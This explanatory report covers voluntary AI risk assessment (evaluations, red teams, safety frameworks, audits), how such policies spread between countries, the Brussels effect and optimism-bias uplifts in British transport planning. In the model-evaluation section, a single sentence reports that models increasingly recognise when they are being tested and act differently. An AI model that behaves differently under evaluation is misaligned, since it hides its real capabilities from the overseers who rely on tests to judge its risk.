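# Why voluntary AI risk assessment practices spread or stall across countries

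## What counts as a voluntary AI risk assessment, and when is one standard?

A voluntary AI risk assessment is a judgement that an AI developer makes, without being legally required to, about how likely its system is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. The practice developed around frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since 2023, governments and expert bodies have asked the developers of these models to test them for dangerous abilities, weigh the risks and publish the results, but developers have responded unevenly. A few jurisdictions, including the European Union and California, have started to require parts of the practice by law. Most of it was still voluntary in February 2026, when Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second *International AI Safety Report*, an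 evidence review prepared with help from more than 100 experts.

Governments have some reason not to leave risk assessment to companies. Much of the harm a model could do would fall on people who did not build or buy it, and a company that delays a release for extra testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. But major legislation usually takes years, while the best models improve from month to month, so a detailed rule can be out of date before it takes effect.

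### One model and the checks around it

Suppose a company has finished training a general-purpose model and wants to release it in six weeks. The model writes code well and knows a lot of biology. The company wants to know whether the model could help someone break into a hospital's computers or grow a dangerous pathogen.

A voluntary risk assessment usually starts with a model evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Staff give the model a fixed set of tasks, perhaps a few hundred questions about laboratory work, and score the answers. Because the tasks are fixed, staff can compare the score with that of last year's model. Such tests have well-known weaknesses. Once most models score near the top, a test no longer distinguishes between them, and Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently than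 in ordinary use.

Fixed tests also miss whatever their designers did not think of. In a red-team exercise, people or automated systems try to make the model misbehave, as an attacker would, and change their approach as they learn. A biologist on the red team might spend days rephrasing a request that the model refused. Many companies use their own employees for this, and some also bring in outsiders, who tend to notice different things but often have less access. A red team that finds nothing has not shown that the model is safe, because the result depends a good deal on who was on the team, how many attempts they made and what tools the model had.

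Neither exercise is enough to decide whether to release the model. If the model gets 70% of the laboratory questions right and the red team twice coaxes it into giving partial instructions, how dangerous that is depends on facts outside the model: what a reader could already find in a library, how many people would try, and how well the company's filters work. The risk assessment itself consists of weighing all this, and the company's own safety staff and managers normally do it. They may not reach a firm answer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report, in an update to the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. Outsiders also have no established way to validate, before release, a developer's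 decision that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Ideally the company has decided in advance how it will respond to such results. A safety framework is its published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its frontier models. Most frameworks center on if-then commitments, such as a commitment to tighten security, restrict access and monitor use if a model can meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon. In the example, staff would check the framework to see which tests to run in the six weeks and which result would delay the release. The company writes the framework itself and can rewrite it. After testing, many companies also publish a system card, which describes how they trained the model, what the tests found and where the model falls short.

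A third-party audit is a check by an outside body of either a company's model or its practices. An auditor of the model examines what the model can do and may rerun the company's evaluations. Auditing the practices means checking whether the company followed its own framework, which requires records, interviews and dates. A company can truthfully announce that outsiders tested its model even if nobody has ever audited its practices.

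### From recommendation to law

The company in the example might run these checks for many reasons, which differ mainly in what happens if it does not bother.

Recommendations are at the weak end of the range. A government institute or expert panel publishes advice, and a company can ignore it with few people noticing. A public pledge is a little stronger, because the chief executive has signed it publicly and journalists can later ask whether the company kept it. Lawyers call both of these soft law. In *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, Pasqua attributes the pressure to comply to reputation, public scrutiny and companies' internal governance, but concedes that firms may ignore soft law when commercial or political pressure is strong.

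Funders and buyers can make risk assessment a condition of funding or purchase. Suppose a health ministry will not buy access to a company's new model until it has seen a test report. No statute obliges the company to test, and it can walk away from the contract, but it would lose the revenue. The ministry is acting as a gatekeeper, a body whose approval an organisation needs in order to proceed. Funders and scientific journals can play the same role. The strongest form of pressure is a law with penalties, under which a regulator can fine the company or stop the sale.

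A voluntary practice is something an organisation has promised to do, or that others have asked it to do, with no legal penalty for not doing it. A mandate is a requirement imposed by someone with the power to refuse, fine or withhold money. The ministry's condition is therefore a mandate, although no parliament voted for it, while the company's testing remains legally voluntary. These are two ends of a scale, and many important cases fall between them.

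Public debate tends to overlook the differences along this scale. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI rules in five jurisdictions, points out that the word "regulation" is used both for Britain's "pro-innovation approach to AI regulation", which contained no binding requirements, and for the EU's AI Act, which carries financial penalties. Citizens who mistake the British kind for the European kind may believe that the law protects them when it does not.

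Some voluntary instruments are also tied to binding law. Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but the code exists to help them comply with the AI Act, which is binding. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way. A binding rule can be short-lived, and an established practice might well outlast it. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most advanced systems to report the computing power they used in training, but President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, in January 2025.

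Practices also move along the scale. Pasqua traces the AI Act's requirements on transparency and accountability to ethics guidelines that an EU expert group drew up in 2019. The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 could follow the same route. According to its text, it may later "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), so it belongs with the public pledges for now.

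### Four levels of adoption

How far an organisation has adopted a practice is a separate question from where the practice sits on that scale. People often confuse four things when they describe adoption: signing a promise, publishing a policy, carrying it out, and having someone else check.

An organisation has signed when it has put its name to a promise. The evidence is a public, dated list of names. For the company in the example, signing might take an afternoon and would not change the model awaiting release.

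A company has published when it has released its own document that outsiders can read, such as a safety framework or a system card. An unpublished policy counts for little because critics can't compare it with the company's conduct. Governments can also fail to publish. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and had still not released it the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

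A company has carried out the practice when it has run the tests and acted on the results as it said it would. To show this, it would need to provide results detailed enough to interpret, test dates from before the release, and some sign that a bad result would have changed the plan. Companies hold nearly all of that evidence themselves. Bengio and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 organisations in a G7 reporting scheme, few of which disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether the controls they described matched real outcomes. Some of the missing evidence comes from leaks. Duball relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

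The last level, an outside check, requires that a body the company does not control has examined the matter and reached a finding. The evidence is the name of the body, a description of its access, and the finding. Announcing a forthcoming audit is not enough. The six companies in the September accord have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the hiring deadline without having had an outside check.

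Organisations do not always move through these levels in order. Several developers published safety frameworks, starting in 2023, before governments at a May 2024 summit in Seoul collected signatures for a commitment to do so. A company might also test its models carefully without signing anything, so a count of signatures can miss real testing.

More often, though, the count is too high because it relies on signatures, and fewer companies provide evidence that is harder to produce. Sixteen developers signed in Seoul. Eighteen months later, at least 12 companies had published or announced a framework. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still described outside assessments of whether companies followed their frameworks as limited, partly because no standardised audit existed.

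Signature counts also mislead in less obvious ways. The same companies sign repeatedly. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the EU code, the September 2026 accord and, six weeks later, an international declaration in Paris, so a tally would record six signatures from two companies. More than two dozen companies had signed the EU code by December 2025, but its provisions on evaluating and reducing risk apply only to the most advanced models. Many of the signatories are small firms that are unlikely to have such a model, so signing commits them to little. A pledge may also describe what a company already does, as Rugaber and colleagues note of parts of the September accord. To that extent, a signature overstates the pledge's effect even if the company fully complies.

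Signatures are still useful. If compliance with soft law depends on reputation, someone has to be able to point to a promise, and a signed, dated text is easier to point to than a general expectation. But a signature is only evidence that the signatory made a commitment, not that anyone ran a test.

### When a practice is standard

Here, a practice is standard when most of the relevant organisations do it, including those that would rather not, and when organisations that leave it out face negative consequences. This differs from a standard in the sense of a document, such as ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how organisations manage AI.

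For assessments of severe risk, the relevant organisations are the companies that train frontier models. There are few of them, so one large company not taking part matters more than a dozen small firms joining. "Do it" means carrying out the practice, because publishing a policy doesn't protect anyone if staff ignore it.

The reluctant companies matter because enthusiastic ones would probably run the tests anyway. If only the enthusiastic companies test, they alone spend the staff time and delay their releases, which helps their competitors. This arrangement can seem stable for years and then fail when competition increases.

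The penalty for skipping an assessment does not have to be a legal one. In the example of the company with six weeks to release, a rival might announce a launch date three weeks in, and the head of sales might then propose dropping the biology tests. A colleague could object that the health ministry will cancel its order, that the regulator will fine the company, or that reporters will notice the missing system card. Any one of these penalties would be enough. If the only objection is that the company once promised to run the tests, whether it runs them depends on the character of the people making the decision.

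By this measure, a practice can be common without being standard. Bengio and colleagues confirm that publishing test results in a system card is common, but a company might still lose nothing by leaving them out. Even a compulsory practice may not be standard if nobody enforces the rule and companies know it.

### The main instruments

Most of the record consists of a few pledges, reporting schemes and laws. The oldest is the set of promises the White House obtained in 2023, preserved in an archived fact sheet titled *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (Biden-Harris Administration). The newest international text is the Paris declaration on common evaluation methods and independent checks. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six governments and ten companies among its first signatories and leaves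 it open to more.

| Instrument | Date | Who is covered | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments | 2023 | Leading AI companies that signed | No |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | 16 developers from several countries at signing | No |
| G7 Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework | 2025 | Developers of advanced AI that choose to report | No |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | 2025 | Companies that choose to sign | No, but the EU AI Act, which it supports, does |
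| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | 2025 | Developers of frontier models | Yes |
| White House Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (owner of xAI) | No |
| Paris call for AI safety and security | November 2026 | Governments, companies and civil society groups that signed | No |

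## How do policies spread from one country to another?

Since 2023, governments in North America, Europe and Asia have produced pledges, guidance and laws on AI risk, many of them similarly worded. Some governments may have copied others, while some probably reached the same idea on their own. Policy diffusion occurs when one government's choice of policy changes the chance that another adopts it. Gilardi, in the handbook chapter *Transnational diffusion*, reports a consensus that diffusion results from interdependence. If two governments adopt the same rule without affecting each other, that is therefore not diffusion.

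Most research on how policies spread concerns older policies, such as state lotteries, welfare benefits and smoking bans. Researchers have decades of records on these, but not yet on AI policies.

### Four ways a policy can spread

Suppose the technology ministry of a mid-sized country is deciding whether to make AI developers submit test results before releasing a model. A neighbouring country introduced such a rule three years ago. Researchers usually distinguish four ways outside events could affect the ministry's decision: learning, competition, emulation and coercion.

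Officials who learn from other countries look at results. The ministry's staff would want to know whether the neighbour's rule had caught a dangerous model, what it cost, and whether the politicians who passed it suffered politically. Encouraging answers would raise their estimate of the rule's value and make them more likely to recommend it. Results are often hard to measure, so officials may instead take wide adoption and few repeals as a good sign. If officials are learning, successful policies should spread further than failed ones, even between distant places. The effect should also last, because evidence that a rule works stays useful for years.

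Competition for business can spread a policy or slow it down. Officials watch what rival countries require and whether companies or investors are moving in response. If a neighbouring country has no testing rule, a ministry might hold back from introducing one for fear of losing developers. Competition can also pull governments towards a common rule if companies would rather deal with one set of requirements than several. If competition is driving adoption, a country's choices should depend on what its closest economic rivals do, and the effect should last as long as those rivals keep their policies.

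An official who emulates cares about who adopted a policy and gives little thought to its effects. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) compares this to a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did, whereas learning is more like seeing someone burn a hand on a stove and keeping away. The ministry might adopt the testing rule because a country it admires has one and it wants to look like a modern regulator. Such copying can leave a rule on the books with nobody assigned to carry it out. Typically, smaller governments follow a prominent one soon after it acts, sometimes borrowing its wording. The effect should fade quickly, since officials who have not copied the leader within a year or two have usually turned to other things.

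Coercion occurs when a more powerful body, such as a larger state, an international organisation or a higher level of government, attaches a threat or a reward to a policy. Officials under pressure then work out what they would lose by refusing. The US federal government got states to lower speed limits and raise drinking ages by threatening to withhold highway money. The European Union requires countries to change their laws before they can join. To identify coercion, a researcher would look for a demand with a known date, followed by adoption among the governments that depend most on whoever made it. A higher authority can also block a policy, for instance with a national law that forbids local rules.

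Diffusion may begin well before a law passes, so counting only laws could miss its early stages. *Policy Diffusion*, a study of smoking restrictions in US states, found that the spread of restrictions among the states connected to a given state helped predict some of the ways people in that state described the issue.

### Estimating the influence of peers

To test for diffusion, researchers usually compile yearly records of which governments have adopted a policy. Each country appears once a year until it adopts, and then leaves the data. For every country and year, the researchers estimate a probability *p* of adoption. They work with the logarithm of the odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), because it can take any value, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. In its simplest form the model is:

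log-odds of adopting this year = baseline + effect of the country's own traits + *c* × weighted share of peers that have adopted

The country's own traits might include its income, the size of its AI industry and the party in power. The researcher chooses which countries count as peers and how much weight each one gets. A researcher who suspects competition might weight countries by how much they trade with each other, while one who suspects emulation might put all the weight on one admired neighbour. If the coefficient *c* is clearly above zero, countries are more likely to adopt when their peers already have.

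A hypothetical country has baseline log-odds of −3, and its own traits don't change them. If none of its peers has the policy, its odds of adopting it this year are about 0.05, a 4.7% chance. If half its peers, by weight, have the policy and *c* is 1.5, the log-odds rise by 0.75 to −2.25, and the chance rises to 9.5%.

The gap is easy to overlook in one year, but it grows and can matter a good deal over a parliamentary term. If none of its peers have adopted, the country has a 95.3% chance of not adopting in any one year and a 78% chance of not adopting for five years, so its chance of adopting within five years is 22%. That chance rises to 39% if half its peers have adopted throughout, and to 63% if all of them have.

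*c* can be positive even if peers had no influence. Suppose criminals use a chatbot to shut down a hospital, and a dozen rich countries with similar health systems independently decide to require testing. Most of them have the rule within two years, so each appears in the data to be following its peers. In the earlier invented example, an event that raised the country's log-odds of adoption by 0.75 would produce the same 9.5% chance even if *c* were zero.

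Researchers can add a separate term for each year, which removes the effect of events that affect all countries equally. This does not help if an event affects some countries more than others and the most affected countries are each other's peers. This is common because countries that trade a lot with each other or share a border tend to be alike in other ways. Controlling for a country's traits helps only if the researcher has measured the right ones. More convincing evidence comes from things a shared event would not produce, such as copied text, records of who consulted whom, or a peer effect that fades at the speed one particular mechanism predicts.

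### Anti-smoking rules in 675 American cities

Shipan and Volden had unusually good data for telling the mechanisms apart. The data covered the years 1975 to 2000 and all 675 US cities that had at least 50,000 inhabitants in 2000. They studied three kinds of rule: limits on smoking in government buildings, limits on smoking in restaurants, and limits on young people's access to cigarettes. This gave them about 34,000 observations, one per city, year and type of rule. They fitted a model like the one above, with a term for each year and controls for factors such as income, education, the number of health workers and the strength of the tobacco lobby. In a typical year, a city that lacked a given rule had about a 1.5% chance of passing it.

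They then built a separate measure for each mechanism. They use the word "imitation" for what others call emulation.

| Mechanism | Measure | Change in the odds that a city adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Share of the state's population living in cities with the rule | 49% higher for each extra 10 percentage points |
| Competition | Population of cities within 10 miles that lack the rule, relative to the city's own | 33% lower for an increase of one standard deviation |
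| Emulation | Whether the nearest larger city has the rule | About three times as high |
| Coercion | Whether the state has a similar law | 26% lower |
| Coercion | Whether the state forbids or limits local rules | 94% lower |

These figures come from models that test one mechanism at a time, which overstates the effect of some mechanisms. When Shipan and Volden put all four into one model, the coefficient for emulation fell by more than half, leaving the odds of adoption about 58% higher if the nearest larger city had the rule. It fell because cities also learn from larger neighbours, and the simpler model counted some of that learning as emulation. The coefficient for learning fell by about a fifth and the one for competition by about a quarter, while those for coercion hardly changed.

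To see which effects lasted, the study replaced current conditions in other cities with conditions two years earlier. The coefficient for emulation again dropped by almost half and was barely distinguishable from zero. The effects of learning and competition each shrank by less than a quarter, and the effect of coercion also persisted. The theory predicts this pattern. A shared event is a poor explanation for it, because there is no obvious reason such an event would make the nearest larger city matter only briefly.

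City size mattered too. A rule in the nearest larger city raised the odds of adoption by 59% for a city of 50,000 people and by 34% for a city of 500,000, but had no effect on cities above about 1.2 million. Fear of losing business to neighbours disappeared at a population of around 147,000. Larger cities also responded more strongly to the experience of others, which Shipan and Volden attribute to their bigger and more professional governments. Small countries with few technical staff may similarly copy the AI rules of large ones, but a study of American city councils is not enough to show that.

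The measure of learning is the weakest part of the study. Shipan and Volden did not observe whether officials read any evidence. They counted opportunities to learn, and defended this by pointing out that health researchers had found the rules effective and that cities had rarely repealed them. AI risk assessment has no comparable record of proven results. If thirty governments required it over the next few years, the same method would show a lot of learning even if there had been little evidence to learn from.

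State governments in this study used coercion to stop local rules, whereas in most international examples coercion pushes governments to adopt a policy. Tobacco companies lobbied for such state laws as a strategy. The threat of a state ban could temporarily increase local rulemaking. North Carolina gave its localities three months to act before its ban on new local rules took effect, and they passed 89 new rules, compared with 16 in all the years before.

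### Do the four categories hold up?

The overlap between emulation and learning in the smoking data is part of a larger problem. Some political scientists object that researchers collected the four mechanisms from explanations in existing studies instead of deriving them from a common theory. As a result, each label covers several different things. "Learning" can mean that an official revises an estimate in light of new facts, or that a community of experts gradually agrees on what counts as knowledge. "Competition" combines a cause, the side effects at home of a policy abroad, with only one possible response, when a government could also propose a joint standard. "Coercion" covers both arbitrary pressure by a powerful state and the legal conditions of joining a union, and "emulation" has become the label for whatever the other three don't cover.

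Researchers have used the same indicators for different mechanisms, so their results are hard to compare. Geographical distance is the usual example. Neighbouring countries learn from, compete with and imitate each other, so a finding that neighbours adopt the same policies does not show which of these mechanisms was responsible.

The critics would instead sort cases by whether governments are calculating consequences or acting on shared ideas, and by whether the parties, or the policies they are choosing between, have equal standing. This gives four types, each with one route within a policy field, such as health or technology, and one across fields.

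| Type of diffusion | Why a government adopts | Route within one policy field | Route across policy fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest-driven | It serves the country's own interests, and nobody has legal authority over the decision | Agencies with a common problem exchange information | A policy abroad causes trouble at home, for example by drawing away investors |
| Rights-driven | Legal rights and duties are at stake | A higher court or level of government demands compliance | An organisation makes the policy a condition of membership |
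| Ideology-driven | The policy fits values that a group shares across borders | Coalitions of advocates work in several countries | Related political parties exchange ideas, and one of them wins power |
| Recognition-driven | The policy has gained special standing as a solution | Experts single it out as best practice | Its promoters have it ready when the issue is suddenly in the news |

The last row is probably the most useful addition for AI policy. Suppose a panel of experts recommends model evaluations, and a ministry with no technical staff adopts them on the panel's word. A researcher using the older list would have to call this either learning or emulation, and neither fits well. But the new types depend heavily on motives, which are harder to observe than adoption dates. They were also designed for liberal democracies, so they would need adapting before being applied to China. Most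 empirical studies still use the four older names.

### The Brussels effect

The debate about how AI rules spread has centred on the European Union. The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules beyond the EU's borders, through companies' products or other countries' laws. The legal scholar Anu Bradford developed the idea to explain why companies often follow EU rules where no law requires them to.

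Suppose a company sells hiring software in Germany and Brazil, and EU law requires the software to keep detailed records. The company could make a simpler version for Brazil, but maintaining two products is expensive, so it sells the EU version in both countries. Lawyers call this the de facto Brussels effect. The company now bears a cost in Brazil that its local competitors avoid, and it may lobby for a Brazilian law that holds them to the same requirements. If Brazil passes a law modelled on the EU's, that is the de jure Brussels effect.

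Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, sets out the five conditions under which Bradford's theory predicts this:

- The EU market is large enough that companies want to be in it.
- The EU has the capacity to design rules and impose them.
- Its rules are strict enough that a product which meets them will usually be legal elsewhere.
- Regulation does not greatly change demand for the product.
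- Companies cannot easily split the product into an EU version and a version for everyone else.

The best-known case is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, notes that the GDPR inspired privacy laws in California and Brazil, and that companies such as Apple and Google adopted its standards worldwide.

The Brussels effect is distinct from the AI Act's direct legal reach. The Act binds any provider in the world whose AI reaches users in the EU, as Nagrath (2026) complains on behalf of US companies in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*. An American developer that follows the Act for its European customers is obeying a law that applies to it. The Brussels effect begins when the developer also follows the Act for its customers in Brazil.

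Two years before the EU adopted the Act, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, used these conditions to forecast its influence. They tentatively concluded that both kinds of effect were likely for parts of the Act. They expected the de facto effect mainly from large US technology companies whose systems the draft classed as "high-risk", which covered an estimated 5–15% of the EU's AI market. They considered medical devices and some software for managing workers strong candidates, and credit scoring a weaker one because lenders tend to serve a single region and can adapt to local rules. They also thought the effect might extend to the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products, although the draft did not class these as high-risk.

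They thought the EU's major trading partners were the most likely to copy its rules into their own laws, and that China was more likely to do so than the United States. Other governments might adopt similar laws because they thought the EU's text was good, encountered it in international negotiations, were responding to companies that already complied, or faced trade rules that rewarded adoption. These routes correspond roughly to several of the four mechanisms, so finding a Brussels effect would not show which mechanism produced it.

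In theory, risk assessment looks like a good candidate for the de facto effect, because a company that has tested a model for its European release already has the results for the same model everywhere else. But a company can release the model in the United States before doing the European paperwork, or keep it out of Europe altogether.

### Has anyone copied the AI Act?

Few countries have so far adopted laws like the EU's AI Act. Anda Bologa of the Center for European Policy Analysis reviewed countries' approaches to AI regulation after South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024. She found that Peru had two laws resembling the EU's, though analysts doubted that it could enforce them. Norway was incorporating the EU's Act into its own law. Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks but had not passed them. Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Switzerland, Singapore and Japan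 had chosen lighter approaches.

South Korea's AI law borrows the EU's language of risk and transparency but sets much weaker requirements. Developers of "high-impact" systems only have to file a risk review with the ministry, and outside certification is optional. Fines stop at 30 million won (about €21,000), whereas the EU can fine a company up to 7% of its worldwide turnover. Whether South Korea counts as an adopter therefore depends on whether adoption means having a law that mentions risk or requiring checks before launch.

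CEPA gives several reasons why other countries might not copy the EU's AI Act. The Act is so complicated that even EU lawyers struggle with it, and it arrived before international bodies had settled on an approach. It also makes companies pay much of the cost upfront, for documentation and assessment, before they sell anything. Almada adds that many countries lack the experts to run such a system, that some governments want to develop their own solutions, and that companies that might have lobbied for EU-style laws may lobby against them if they find the rules too burdensome. He expects the Act to have some influence, but less than the GDPR had, and cites as one example Colorado's AI law, which American lawyers have described as influenced by the EU's approach.

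Limited recent evidence suggests the same. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) compares eight jurisdictions as of mid-August 2026. Britain still relied on its existing regulators for each sector, while Japan and Singapore used guidance to industry extensively. South Korea combined its law with support for the AI industry. The eight were chosen for their differences, so they can't show how common each approach is worldwide.

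Crum questions whether imitation should have been expected at all. Privacy was a familiar problem with established laws, whereas governments are unsure what risks AI poses and which remedies work. Under such uncertainty, he expects what political scientists call experimentalist governance, in which several governments try different approaches, watch one another and copy selectively, and none sets the rules for the rest. The EU would then be influenced by others as well as influencing them. One example that supports him is the AI Act's definition of an AI system, which came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. But Crum was assessing the Act's likely effect, and said in August 2025 that it was too early to judge the results.

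Few countries have copied EU law, which counts against the de jure forecast more than the de facto one. Companies could be selling EU-compliant products in Japan and Brazil even if those countries have not passed similar laws, and a survey of legislation would not show this. Finding out would require comparing the product versions that companies sell inside and outside the EU, or the tests they run on them.

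### Evidence from government registers and school guidance

Very little of the evidence on how AI policy spreads is causal, and hardly any of it concerns risk assessment. The work on the Brussels effect consists mostly of forecasts and surveys of countries. Two studies from 2026 have much better data, but one is about the AI systems governments use themselves and the other about advice to schools.

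Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, compared public registers of the AI systems that government bodies use. They collected 8,368 records covering 72 countries and noted which of 23 kinds of information each register has a field for. Nearly all the registers have fields for basic information such as a system's name and the organisation responsible for it. Only the Dutch and American registers have fields for risks, and only the French and American ones have fields for external evaluation.

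Das and Guha's comparison of registers gives no good evidence that their designs converged. If governments were copying one another's designs, registers from around the same time might look alike. Das and Guha scored each pair of registers by dividing the number of fields they share by the number that either one has, so identical designs score 1. Pairs that appeared within two years of each other averaged 0.540, and the other pairs averaged 0.504. When the researchers shuffled the adoption dates at random many times, they got a gap at least as large about 18% of the time (p = 0.184). The registers also did not fall into clear regional groups.

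This is a weak test, as the researchers partly acknowledge. It uses only 120 pairs, and the same register appears in many of them, so it could easily miss a real but modest effect. Governments may also copy the idea of a register and then design their own, so the policy can spread even when the forms differ. Even if the designs had converged, that might have been because every government faces the same administrative problem.

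The registers show how far adoption on paper can be from adoption in practice. The US register has the broadest design, with 21 of the 23 fields, but on average agencies have filled in only 55% of the available information. Argentina's has only five fields, and all of them are complete. Das and Guha also cite an OECD survey in which 35 of 36 countries used AI somewhere in government. Only three of them had a compulsory register of uses, and another ten had one that agencies could choose to contribute to.

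The study of schools comes closer to showing who copied whom. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) traced the sources cited in 1,539 pages of non-binding guidance on AI in schools, issued by 35 US states and Puerto Rico. It found 61 citations of one state's work by another. Most only point the reader to the other state's document, but in eight cases the citing state openly borrowed from the other state's work. North Dakota, for example, built on North Carolina's plan for introducing AI. The most cited states, Oregon, Washington and North Carolina, were among the first to publish. Publishing early did not always lead to many citations, however, since only four states cite California, which was the second to publish.

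The states borrowed more from sources outside government. Twenty-eight of the 36 documents cite TeachAI, a non-profit initiative that publishes model guidance for schools. Wyoming used its template word for word, and Utah and West Virginia adapted it. States in the same region were no more alike in their sources than states in different regions, and neither a state's wealth nor its politics predicted what its guidance covered.

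This kind of borrowing would distort the standard model's results. If ten states take their text from TeachAI, they will adopt similar guidance within a few years of each other, and the results may suggest that the states influenced one another. Citations and matching passages reveal the common source. It is hard to say whether the states learned from TeachAI or emulated it, in the older terms. Memon and colleagues suspect that state agencies, short of time and expertise, relied on organisations they regarded as experts, which is close to the expert route in the newer typology.

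Citations are limited evidence of influence, because officials may cite a document they barely used or use one they don't cite. Early documents have also had longer to collect citations, and the researchers didn't adjust for this. The paper discloses that its first author helped write Washington's guidance, one of the most cited documents. A more basic limitation is that the study includes only places that issued guidance, so it can describe where the text came from but can't explain why 35 states had issued guidance and the other 15 had not. The researchers leave the mechanisms to future work.

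Researchers can't yet apply even the standard model of policy diffusion to risk assessment of frontier models, because only a few laws address severe risks. Shipan and Volden used roughly 500 adoptions to separate four mechanisms, and they still had trouble telling emulation from learning. For now, researchers will probably learn more by reading drafts of the laws and interviewing the officials who wrote them.

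## Why did Britain require corrections for optimistic forecasts while the United States only recommended them?

Large public projects tend to cost more than their planners forecast. Planners can correct such forecasts through reference class forecasting, which means predicting a project's outcome from the recorded outcomes of similar finished projects. In 2003 the British Treasury began to require government departments to correct their estimates for optimism, and the transport ministry soon adopted this method. In 2005 the American Planning Association, the professional body for US planners, recommended the same method, but few American planners took it up.

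Britain and the United States had similar advice, but with different levels of authority behind it. Many of the projects have finished, so researchers can check whether the forecasts improved. Psychologists call correcting forecasts for optimism "debiasing", which is different from auditing hiring software for discrimination.

### Honest mistakes and shaded figures

Optimism bias is the tendency to underestimate a project's cost and duration and overestimate its benefits. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky traced it to what they called the inside view, in which planners forecast a project from its own details. A team planning a tram line, for example, estimates the track, the stations and the months of work. Each estimate may be reasonable, but the team leaves too little room for problems such as a bankrupt contractor or an uncharted sewer, because nobody can predict which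 ones will occur. Planners who take the outside view start from the final costs of earlier tram lines, which already include such problems.

Some planners knowingly misstate costs, benefits or risks to win approval, which is called strategic misrepresentation. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) describes why public funding encourages it. Local governments compete for central government money, an honest estimate might lose them the project, and taxpayers cover the extra cost later.

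Bent Flyvbjerg, who brought reference class forecasting into infrastructure planning, expected it to achieve little where political pressure was the main cause of bad forecasts. Honest planners might welcome a better method, but he expected little from it in these cases because planners who shade their figures will probably look for a way around it. Kahneman disagreed. In correspondence with Park in 2015, he argued that the method reduces both honest mistakes and deliberate distortion because it relies directly on past results, provided that an independent agency does the checking.

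The Treasury largely avoided this argument by defining "optimism bias" in its 2002 review as the amount by which actual costs and durations exceed the estimates. Flyvbjerg uses the term only for the psychological error, while Kahneman also uses it for deliberate distortion. Under the Treasury's definition, an official can add 15% to a council's estimate without accusing anyone of lying.

### From past overruns to an uplift

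Flyvbjerg (2004), in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*, wrote the guidance that introduced the method to British transport planning. Planners begin by choosing a reference class, a group of finished projects similar to the new one. The class has to be large enough for meaningful statistics, normally at least ten projects, but narrow enough that its members really are comparable. For each project, planners calculate:

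overrun = (actual cost − estimated cost) / estimated cost

Analysts calculate each project's cost overrun by removing inflation and comparing the final cost with the estimate the government had when it approved the project. They then sort the overruns from lowest to highest to get a distribution.

Suppose the class contains ten roads, with overruns of −10%, −5%, 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 30%, 35% and 60%. Adding 10% to each original budget would have been enough for five roads, so planners who accept a 50% risk of going over budget add 10%. Adding 30% would have been enough for eight, so planners who accept only a 20% risk add 30%. The percentage they add is called the uplift.

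Finally, planners decide where the new project belongs in the distribution. Most should treat it as average for its class. A team that has managed its risks unusually well can argue for a smaller uplift, but Flyvbjerg warns that this step relies partly on intuition, so optimism can return. Choosing the class also takes some judgement. A guided bus can count as a road or rail scheme, depending on its design, and in 2004 the rail uplift at a 50% risk was more than twice the road uplift.

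### A £100 million project

The 2004 uplifts for roads came from 172 projects, 128 of them British. Suppose a council estimates that a new road will cost £100 million. If it accepts a 50% risk of overrun, it adds 15% and budgets £115 million. If it accepts only a 20% risk, it adds 32% and budgets £132 million. For a railway with the same estimate, the uplifts are 40% and 57%, so the budgets would be £140 million and £157 million.

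The consultancy Oxford Global Projects later recalculated the uplifts using data from 977 roads and 355 railways, in the Department for Transport's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (2020). The table shows the budget for the same £100 million estimate at final approval.

| Uplifts | Road, 50% risk | Road, 20% risk | Railway, 50% risk | Railway, 20% risk |
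|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 guidance | £115m | £132m | £140m | £157m |
| 2020 update, worldwide projects | £116m | £147m | £119m | £160m |
| 2020 update, British projects only | £118m | £137m | Too few projects | Too few projects |

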